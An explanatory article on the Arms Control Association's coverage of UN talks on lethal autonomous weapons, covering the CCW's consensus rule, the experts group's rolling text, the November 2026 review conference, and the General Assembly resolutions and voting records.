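# The Arms Control Association on the UN talks about lethal autonomous weapons

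## What is the Arms Control Association, and which talks does it report on?

The Arms Control Association is a nonpartisan membership organization in Washington that promotes arms control, meaning agreements between states to limit weapons. It focuses mainly on nuclear weapons, but its magazine, *Arms Control Today*, also follows the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Those talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Since 2023, the UN General Assembly in New York has also addressed the subject.

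### The Association and its magazine

The Arms Control Association dates its founding to 1971. According to its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*, it began as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and became independent in 1972. Its first board chair, William Foster, had helped negotiate the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and its second, Gerard Smith, had been chief US negotiator of the 1972 arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Its journal took the name *Arms Control Today* in 1974. Most of the campaigns in the history concern nuclear weapons, such as those on test bans, the New START treaty with Russia and the Iran deal. Autonomous weapons appear in it only once, in an entry for 2021, when the Association and the European Leadership Network started a project on emerging technologies that also covered hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons.

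Michael Klare, a retired professor of peace and security studies, is the magazine's regular reporter on the subject. He covered the Geneva talks in 2018 and was still writing about military AI in the summer of 2026. He is also the secretary of the Association's board and a senior visiting fellow there. The Association's *Michael Klare* describes his field as emerging technologies and how arms control can reduce the harm they do. Because he is an officer of an organization that wants the talks to end in binding law, his interpretation of events is worth comparing with other records, though this is no reason to distrust his facts.

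Three kinds of text about autonomous weapons carry the Association's name, but only its position papers state its policy. A standing notice in *News & Analysis*, in its magazine Arms Control Today, attributes every opinion in the magazine to the author alone.

Klare usually writes news reports. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (Klare, 2018) contains dates, positions and a long quotation from a State Department lawyer, all of which can be checked. It also attributes US resistance to "instinctive hostility" toward international limits, which is Klare's interpretation.

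Signed features by outside authors are meant to argue a position. Arms Control Today's *Submissions and Letters* asks contributors to analyze a policy problem and propose a remedy, and rules out "journalistic accounts." The most useful example here is Kmentt (2025), *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Alexander Kmentt heads the disarmament department of Austria's foreign ministry, and Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, so he writes as a participant, though he says the views are his own. The magazine also runs a "New Voices" series for authors aged 35 or younger. For the November 2024 issue, Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a former intern at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), wrote about differences within the Global South. According to VCDNP's summary of the piece, *The Global South and Autonomous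 Weapons Controls*, small states there tend to want strict binding rules, while China and India are acquiring the weapons.

The Arms Control Association sets out its own policy in its *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024), where it calls for binding law, mainly because of the risk of nuclear war.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

No definition of lethal autonomous weapons has legal force. Kmentt's definition, which is close to common usage, describes weapons that select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention once a human has activated them.

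One example is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead inside it. A crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air defenses, and it circles there, searching for radar signals. When it detects one that matches its programming, it dives onto the source and explodes. People choose the area and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or approves the dive.

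A remotely piloted drone also flies with no one on board, but a person watches through its cameras and decides whether to fire. It differs from an autonomous weapon in who decides to attack, not in how well it can steer itself. The same machine may operate in both ways. Klare describes unmanned vehicles that could search an area and attack on their own if they lost contact with their operators. He also writes that US policy requires a human "in the loop" before a weapon fires. The Pentagon's wording is looser. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation in Geneva, quotes it as calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander could exercise such judgment when launching a Harpy and never see the target.

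Software that suggests targets is a different case. The Association borrows a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, between "autonomy at rest" in software and "autonomy in motion" in physical machines. A program that ranks possible targets for an officer is an example of autonomy at rest. If the officer really weighs the ranking, the program is an advisory tool. But the Association points out that major powers are automating command systems that can choose a response and send attack orders straight to units, with very little human oversight. Such a system, combined with the weapons that receive its orders, does much the same thing as a Harpy.

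The Geneva talks deal with weapons, but wider military uses of AI have begun to get separate meetings. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reported on the first such meeting under UN auspices, a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026.

Even within this narrower subject, states disagree about what to include. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on keeping the word "lethal." Most others would drop it, since lethality depends on how a weapon is used, and a rule limited to lethal systems might leave out those that injure people or destroy objects. The Harpy is a borderline case, because it targets radars but may well kill their crews.

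A second dispute is over the verb "identify." India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep ordinary guided missiles out. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the definition too narrow. Bruun and colleagues think these seemingly technical disputes come from states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover. That seems right, because a government that already owns a system has a reason to want a definition that excludes it.

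### How the CCW works

Klare's October 2018 report wrongly calls the CCW "a 1990 treaty." States adopted it on 10 October 1980, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and it entered into force on 2 December 1983, according to United Nations records. The Arms Control Association's own fact sheet, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, has both years right, so the error looks like a slip. The SIPRI chapter calls it the "1981" convention, presumably because states could sign it from April 1981.

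The CCW is a framework treaty. The main text contains general provisions, including how to join and how to add new rules, and the actual limits on weapons sit in separate protocols. There are five. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* counted 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, with fewer for each protocol:

| Protocol | Subject | Main rule | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
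| I (1980) | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Bans use | 121 |
| II (1980, amended 1996) | Mines and booby traps | Restricts use; bans undetectable anti-personnel mines | 107 (amended version) |
| III (1980) | Incendiary weapons | Bans attacks on civilians with them | 117 |
| IV (1995) | Blinding lasers | Bans use and transfer | 111 |
| V (2003) | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | Requires clearance and protection of civilians | 99 |

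Klare's 2018 report describes the protocols as "banning landmines, incendiary weapons, and blinding lasers," which overstates the limits on landmines and incendiary weapons. Supporters of new rules like to cite the laser protocol because states agreed to it before anyone had used blinding lasers in war.

The numbers differ because states can choose which protocols to accept. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would therefore not bind the United States or Russia unless they ratified it. The Arms Control Association notes that the convention also has no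 system for verifying compliance.

The parties to the convention meet every year and, among other things, set the tasks and meeting days of any expert group. Every five years they hold a review conference of the whole convention. The calendar in Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* gives the dates of the seventh as 16–20 November 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the experts group) does the detailed drafting. The parties created it in 2016, and it started work in 2017.

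The group's "experts" are mostly diplomats, government lawyers and officers who speak for their states, usually from 80 to 100 governments. The Red Cross, academics and campaigners attend and speak but have no say in the decision. According to UNODA records, the parties gave the group only ten days for 2025, in two five-day sessions.

The group also cannot make law. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature." This meant drafting the parts of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that the results would go to the review conference. States would still have to negotiate, adopt and ratify any treaty after that.

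### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

All these CCW bodies decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text no matter how many others support it. According to Just Security, the experts group's talks often run late into the last night, and the group drops from its report any language that a state still objects to.

The rule also applies to procedure. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with limits on observers, so the parties met informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), a report for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will. The November 2026 review conference closed without launching treaty negotiations after Russia refused the word "negotiate," according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by the treaty advocate Magnus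 Løvold (2026).

Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, can require the UN Secretary-General to call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. But according to the Association, all parties must still agree before the protocol can be added.

One defender of consensus, in den Bosch, argued that it is better to spend extra time on an agreement everyone supports than to settle for a quick one with little support among the militarily significant states. All the major military powers belong to the CCW, but not all of them belong to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Kmentt answers that insisting on unanimity guarantees a standstill and lets governments appear committed to diplomacy while others take the blame. Both can be right, because the consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks by giving each of them a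 veto over the outcome.

Other treaties do not require consensus. Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions must try for general agreement, but if they fail, they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, under rules of procedure that UNODA publishes. Norway and others lost patience with the CCW and negotiated that convention outside it.

The General Assembly decides by voting, and each of the 193 UN members has one vote, including states outside the CCW such as Indonesia, Iran and Ethiopia. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where a simple majority is enough, and then to the full Assembly, which votes again, so no single state can block one. The first resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in the First Committee in November 2023, and the full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. However, such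 resolutions are recommendations, and voting for one does not legally oblige a state to carry it out. The Assembly can convene negotiations on a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

### Binding rules, declarations and the two-tier approach

A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that imposes legal obligations on the states that join it. A political declaration records what governments say they intend to do, and a government that does not follow through faces diplomatic consequences at most. Declarations are easier to agree on, though not always easy. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI early in 2026.

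Most proposals, whatever their legal form, now follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the version that has gained the most support in Geneva, the prohibition covers weapons that no one could use in accordance with international humanitarian law, or the laws of war. These laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The conditions discussed in 2025 for all other autonomous weapons included limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself, as well as self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms.

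How much difference the approach would make depends on which weapons it prohibits. A ban confined to weapons that cannot be used lawfully would mostly restate existing law, though a clear statement may still help commanders and manufacturers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, however accurate they might be. The Association would prohibit weapons that operate in combat without continuous human supervision. On a plain reading, that would include the Harpy, which the ICRC's rule against targeting people would not by itself prohibit because the Harpy hunts radars.

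## Why have the Geneva talks produced no treaty?

The Geneva talks have produced no treaty mainly because the parties to the CCW open negotiations only by consensus, and Russia and the United States have repeatedly refused to agree. *Arms Control Today* has explained the deadlock this way since 2018. The explanation fits the review conference of November 2026 well but the early years less well, because only a minority of governments wanted a treaty then. It also leaves out disagreements about which weapons the rules should cover and how much control people should keep over them.

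### Four reports, 2018 to 2024

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal experts group followed, and in August 2018 it considered whether to move toward negotiations. Klare's report on that session describes three camps. About two dozen countries, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and China, wanted a binding ban on using the weapons. A group led by France and Germany opposed binding law but supported a political declaration on human control. Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States rejected both and asked for more research and discussion. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, told the group that it was "premature" to negotiate a treaty, a declaration or even a code of conduct.

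Klare predicted that the parties' annual meeting that November would agree only to keep talking, and it did. In *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*, Klare attributed this mainly to Russia and "a few other countries."

The sixth review conference, in December 2021, ended much the same way. Russia and other opponents had already stopped the experts group from submitting a report on that year's sessions, according to *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022), and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. It instructed the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures," which Klare quotes accurately from the official decision, reproduced by UNODA (2022). Klare's report also shows that the United States, which had called a code of conduct premature in 2018, was promoting one by 2021.

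In 2023, the parties replaced this task with the more definite one of formulating "elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this mandate "a carefully crafted formula."

*Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) reports that delegates spent much of the August 2024 session on terminology, especially the definition of the weapons and the degree of human oversight, and agreed on very little. India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed "overly restrictive language." Brazil complained that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay, and many delegations said they would consider a treaty through the General Assembly instead. China's position had changed since 2018, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots now counted it among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

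None of the four reports quotes a Russian official. The November 2018 item quotes only Stephen Goose of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and on the 2021 conference Klare quotes only Isabelle Jones, from the same campaign. Dorosin gives the US reasons, but Russia's reasons come only from Klare or from Russia's critics.

### The rolling text

The rolling text was the chair's draft of the "elements." Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and further changes to the first part in September 2025. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus." A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph at one session and reopen it at the next.

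The text begins with a "characterization," a working description of the weapons that stops short of a legal definition. In the December version, it covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. States had long argued over the words "lethal" and "identify." By September 2026 they had also argued over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its makers designed it for. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final session, in den Bosch answered, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." He said the group had considered wording about a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. On this reading, a drone that a pilot normally steers would fit the description if it could also find and attack targets by itself, even if its owner called the autonomous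 mode secondary.

The description excludes attacks in which people choose the timing and the specific target or group of targets. Delegations asked what counted as a "specific group." In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified. A class of targets does not qualify if the weapon picks which of them to attack, so the exception would not cover a Harpy searching for radars.

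Delegations found it harder to agree on control. The rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control," Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. "Context-appropriate" allows the degree of control to vary with the weapon and the place. In March 2026 the US delegation still refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care," according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Control suggests that a person can still limit or stop the weapon after launch, which judgment and care do not require. Many delegations rejected the substitute. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes both countries opposing references to human control at an earlier session.

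Some provisions were dropped from the draft before the last session. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore a requirement that the weapons' effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. It also wanted an explicit ban on systems that lack meaningful human control, because the draft called for such control but did not prohibit weapons that made it impossible.

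In the final week, from 31 August to 4 September, US and Russian representatives deleted or weakened further provisions that had wide support, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. One of these, a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably, had broad support but did not reach the final text, according to an ICRC paper summarized in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

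The experts group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. Under the agreed elements, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command and limit their targets, duration and area of operation. People should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. In the ICRC's view, however, the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

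Shortly before this agreement was adopted, Turkey said that it accepted the word "must" only as a description of obligations each state already had, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. States could therefore approve the same paragraphs while disagreeing about whether they added anything to the law.

### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of negotiations had a majority when the conference began. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, found that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026. A statement by the African Group accounts for part of the increase. Seventy of the 76 were among the CCW's 128 parties. They had endorsed versions of the text from before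 the final week's cuts.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States replied on 4 November by proposing a non-binding instrument and a five-year mandate. The figures below, from 日本時事新聞, compare these proposals with the eventual decision.

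| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Before the conference could discuss any of this, Russia contested the procedure. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine all observers to one slot at the end of the day and to end that slot if any state complained of "politicised" remarks, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The same demand had kept two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before. Ireland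 called it "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States objected too. The dispute disrupted the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also reported, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The parties' previous annual meeting, in November 2025, also left little time for debate, lasting 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will.

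Lack of support did not prevent a treaty. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, listed many more states than had backed the text in September.

The decisive bargaining took place in private. The most detailed account comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and is based partly on what delegates told him. His account shows how the need for consensus can change a text a few words at a time.

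Schialer's draft would have had the experts group negotiate a protocol. By Thursday evening, its main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed by states. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate," and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol." A CCW protocol is a treaty, but an "instrument" could be either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

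On Friday afternoon, a compromise proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol," a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, treaty supporters retreated from a "protocol" to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol," and then to one "containing binding and non-binding elements." At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." This no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions." By half past three, the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate."

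The experts group's mandate ran out in 2026, so if states had failed to agree, the CCW would have had no group working on lethal autonomous weapons. That would have mattered more to states that wanted new rules than to states that did not, which may explain why the majority kept giving way.

The official final document confirms the result. According to 日本時事新聞, it names no objector and gives no reasons for the failure to adopt an agenda, so it does not show who insisted on which words. Other reporting supports the same account, including Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), published on the Friday. The document calls for the experts group to produce an instrument explaining how humanitarian law applies to the weapons and how states should carry it out. The group must also consider whether that law needs further development. Its 2028 report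 is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

### How much does consensus explain?

The magazine's explanation fits 2026 best. Most parties were willing to negotiate, and only five states had opposed negotiations in a General Assembly committee vote three weeks earlier. Under majority voting, the seven-state proposal or Schialer's would have had a good chance of passing.

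In 2018, a treaty would probably have failed even if the talks had decided by vote. By Klare's count, about two dozen of some 120 parties wanted a ban then, and France and Germany were leading a group that opposed binding law. The consensus rule became the main obstacle only as support for a treaty grew.

Other countries besides Russia and the United States also resist a treaty. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often in March 2026 and found that 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten or more times. Klare listed all three among the opponents in 2018. Other reluctant governments, such as Turkey's, can let Russia and the United States do the blocking, so the number of states that openly refuse a text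 may understate the opposition to it.

Klare attributes that opposition to military ambition, since both countries plan to bring autonomous weapons into their forces. The US working paper of November 2026 gives different reasons. According to 日本時事新聞, the paper argues that states can revise a non-binding instrument as technology changes and apply it immediately, without ratification. It also argues that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. These arguments are compatible with Klare's explanation, because a government that wanted to avoid limits on its weapons would also prefer guidelines. Still, the United States was now proposing to draft an instrument, which it had refused to do in 2018. Russia's reasons are harder to establish. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions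 to accept negotiations of any kind, which explains the refusal but not the policy behind it.

Some of the disagreements would also remain if the voting rules changed. The SIPRI yearbook describes a dispute over the word "identify" in which the United Kingdom sided with New Zealand, a sponsor of the seven-state proposal, against India and Japan. Yet in 2024 Stop Killer Robots had listed the United Kingdom, India and Japan together as states that opposed a treaty or were undecided. States could settle the wording by a vote, but those that lost could still refuse to join the treaty.

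Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The successive mandates partly support her view. In 2021 the parties asked the group for "possible measures," in 2023 for "elements of an instrument," and in 2026 for the instrument itself. The group now has a more concrete document to write and must take a position on its legal force, although the verb "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate. But it must do so by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

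## What has the UN General Assembly done since 2023?

The UN General Assembly has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, all by large majorities, but none started treaty negotiations. The Assembly used the first to request a report, the second to set up two days of talks, and the third to urge the CCW parties to finish their draft. The First Committee approved a fourth in autumn 2026. The Assembly could convene negotiations over Russian and American objections, but a treaty made this way would probably not bind either country.

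### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), resolution 78/241, asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views from governments, international organizations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report back the following year. Two months earlier, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee had jointly called for new law, and Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The resolution did not include this deadline or mention a treaty or a ban. It called on states to address the problem "in particular through" the experts group in Geneva.

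On 1 February 2024, UNODA invited every member and observer state to submit views, and the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reproduces those received by 25 May. Klare and Liang put the total at 73 states and 33 civil society organizations, including the Arms Control Association. Some of the 73 appear only through joint texts. Twenty-two Latin American and Iberian countries, for example, are listed as endorsing a 2023 communiqué that calls for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Two of them, Argentina and Nicaragua, abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution, so endorsing such a text is weak evidence of how a government will vote later.

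The report's summary uses phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed" and gives no totals. Klare and Liang cite a count by Stop Killer Robots in which 47 of 58 submissions from states or groups of states favored some form of prohibition or regulation. That category is broader than support for a treaty, since some governments told Guterres that an instrument could be either politically or legally binding. Well under half of the UN's 193 members had replied.

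Governments disagreed about whether new law was needed and where to make it. Several considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Others wanted a treaty to fill gaps in it, or at least to spell out how it applied to these weapons. Several warned that talks outside the experts group could be counterproductive and fragment the work, while others thought a wider forum would include more countries. One suggestion was for the Assembly itself to begin negotiations.

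In his conclusions, Guterres called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and repeated his 2026 deadline. He wanted a treaty to prohibit weapons that no human controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The "and" makes the proposal ambiguous, because it could mean that the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions. Guterres urged the CCW parties to complete their work, encouraged other states to join the convention, and suggested that states might hold informal consultations, but he did not ask the Assembly to take over the Geneva talks.

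### Two days of talks in New York

The Assembly acted on that last suggestion in resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It scheduled two days of open consultations in New York for 2025, with a briefing from the chair of the experts group. All states, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies could take part. But the consultations were meant to improve understanding of the issues "in a manner that supports" the experts group's mandate, and the resolution gave the meeting no power to negotiate. The Assembly noted Guterres's calls for a treaty without endorsing them. It also asked the experts group to finish its work early, preferably by the end of 2025, but the group did not.

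The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and nongovernmental organizations. Although the consultations were open to all UN members, they drew only about as many governments as the experts group usually does. States outside the CCW could take part on equal terms, whereas at the group's Geneva meetings they can attend only as observers.

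### The third resolution, and a fourth

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW parties to work toward completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations." Neither earlier resolution had mentioned negotiations in its operative paragraphs, where the Assembly makes its requests. But Resolution 80/57 did not set a date for negotiations or specify whether the result should be binding.

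In other respects the third text was more cautious than the second. It encouraged "further exchanges" but scheduled none. In 2024 the Assembly noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations", whereas in 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them and added his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what the campaign saw as a clear majority for negotiations.

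The experts group completed a text in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. That is the total number of countries in the CCW.

Later that autumn, 163 states voted for another resolution in the First Committee and five voted against, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly has usually followed with its own vote in December. By then Guterres's deadline could no longer be met. He and the Red Cross had renewed their joint appeal in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), he asked the CCW review conference to move toward negotiating a treaty, but the conference declined.

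### Who voted against

The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The names of the states that voted against come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the University of Padova Human Rights Centre for 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opponents |
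|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | In committee: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | In the Assembly: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In the Assembly: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Small changes in the number of supporters mean little because attendance varies. In 2023, ten fewer states voted in the Assembly than in the committee, which accounts for most of the fall in supporters from 164 to 152.

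The United States neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained on it, but it voted no in 2025. Israel went from abstaining to opposing. India moved the other way: it voted no in committee in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in the Assembly in 2025. China abstained in all three years. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all in or near the region that Russia threatens, also abstained in 2024. Of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

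States can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which show where support weakens. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the paragraph on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. It passed a vaguer paragraph, on the need for a comprehensive approach, by 147 to 0, with 10 abstentions. The paragraph that mentions negotiations received only nine fewer yes votes, and attendance does not explain the difference because the same number of states took part in both votes.

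### How the magazine covered the Assembly

*Arms Control Today* reported on the first resolution in its December 2023 issue and on the second a year later. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) gives both 2024 votes correctly. But the article describes the consultations as a way to advance "slow-moving negotiations on a treaty or agreement," although no negotiations were under way. It also states that the resolution warned that the weapons were developing faster than efforts to control them. The resolution refers to rapid technological development and "utmost urgency" but makes no such comparison.

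Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian disarmament official, told the magazine he regretted that the resolution authorized only two days of consultations and did not focus more explicitly on regulation. He had a central part in the deliberations on it, so his regret suggests that the sponsors settled for less than they wanted. He still welcomed the new venue, saying that governments needed to raise the issue "much higher on the political agenda." He thought the experts group had to move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible, while supporters built momentum in New York. He saw the Assembly as a way to put pressure on the Geneva talks, not to replace them. The report also quotes Stop Killer Robots, which called the resolution a "small step," but it does not quote any government that abstained or voted no.

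*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), in the December 2025 issue, covers two other resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on AI in nuclear command and control. The First Committee approved both on 6 November, the same day it approved the resolution on autonomous weapons, which the article does not mention. The article gives the committee vote on military AI as 166–5–5, while Reaching Critical Will gives it as 163–5–5.

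The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but objected to a similar one this time, saying the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. Klare connects this objection with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The same reasoning probably explains the US vote on autonomous weapons, since the Trump administration reversed the US position on both within a year. The nuclear resolution, which demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, met wider resistance. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, including France and the United Kingdom.

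The military AI resolution led to the separate exchange in Geneva in June 2026, where experts discussed software that suggests targets or courses of action to commanders. Klare reported that the United States did not attend and that Russia's representative opposed any binding measures. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

### A treaty without the CCW

States that want a treaty have two ways to negotiate one outside the CCW. In the first, the General Assembly votes to convene a negotiating conference, as it did in December 2016 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, but because the conference could decide by vote, it was still able to adopt the treaty in July 2017, by 122 votes to 1. The treaty entered into force in 2021. According to the United Nations, it had 74 parties by October 2025, none of which has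 nuclear weapons.

The second way is for a group of governments to invite others to a conference and set its own rules without a UN vote, as Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions. In 2024 Brazil told the experts group that "all avenues should be explored," Klare and Liang reported. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots urged states to start negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so." Supporters of this route argue that waiting for consensus lets a few countries decide for everyone.

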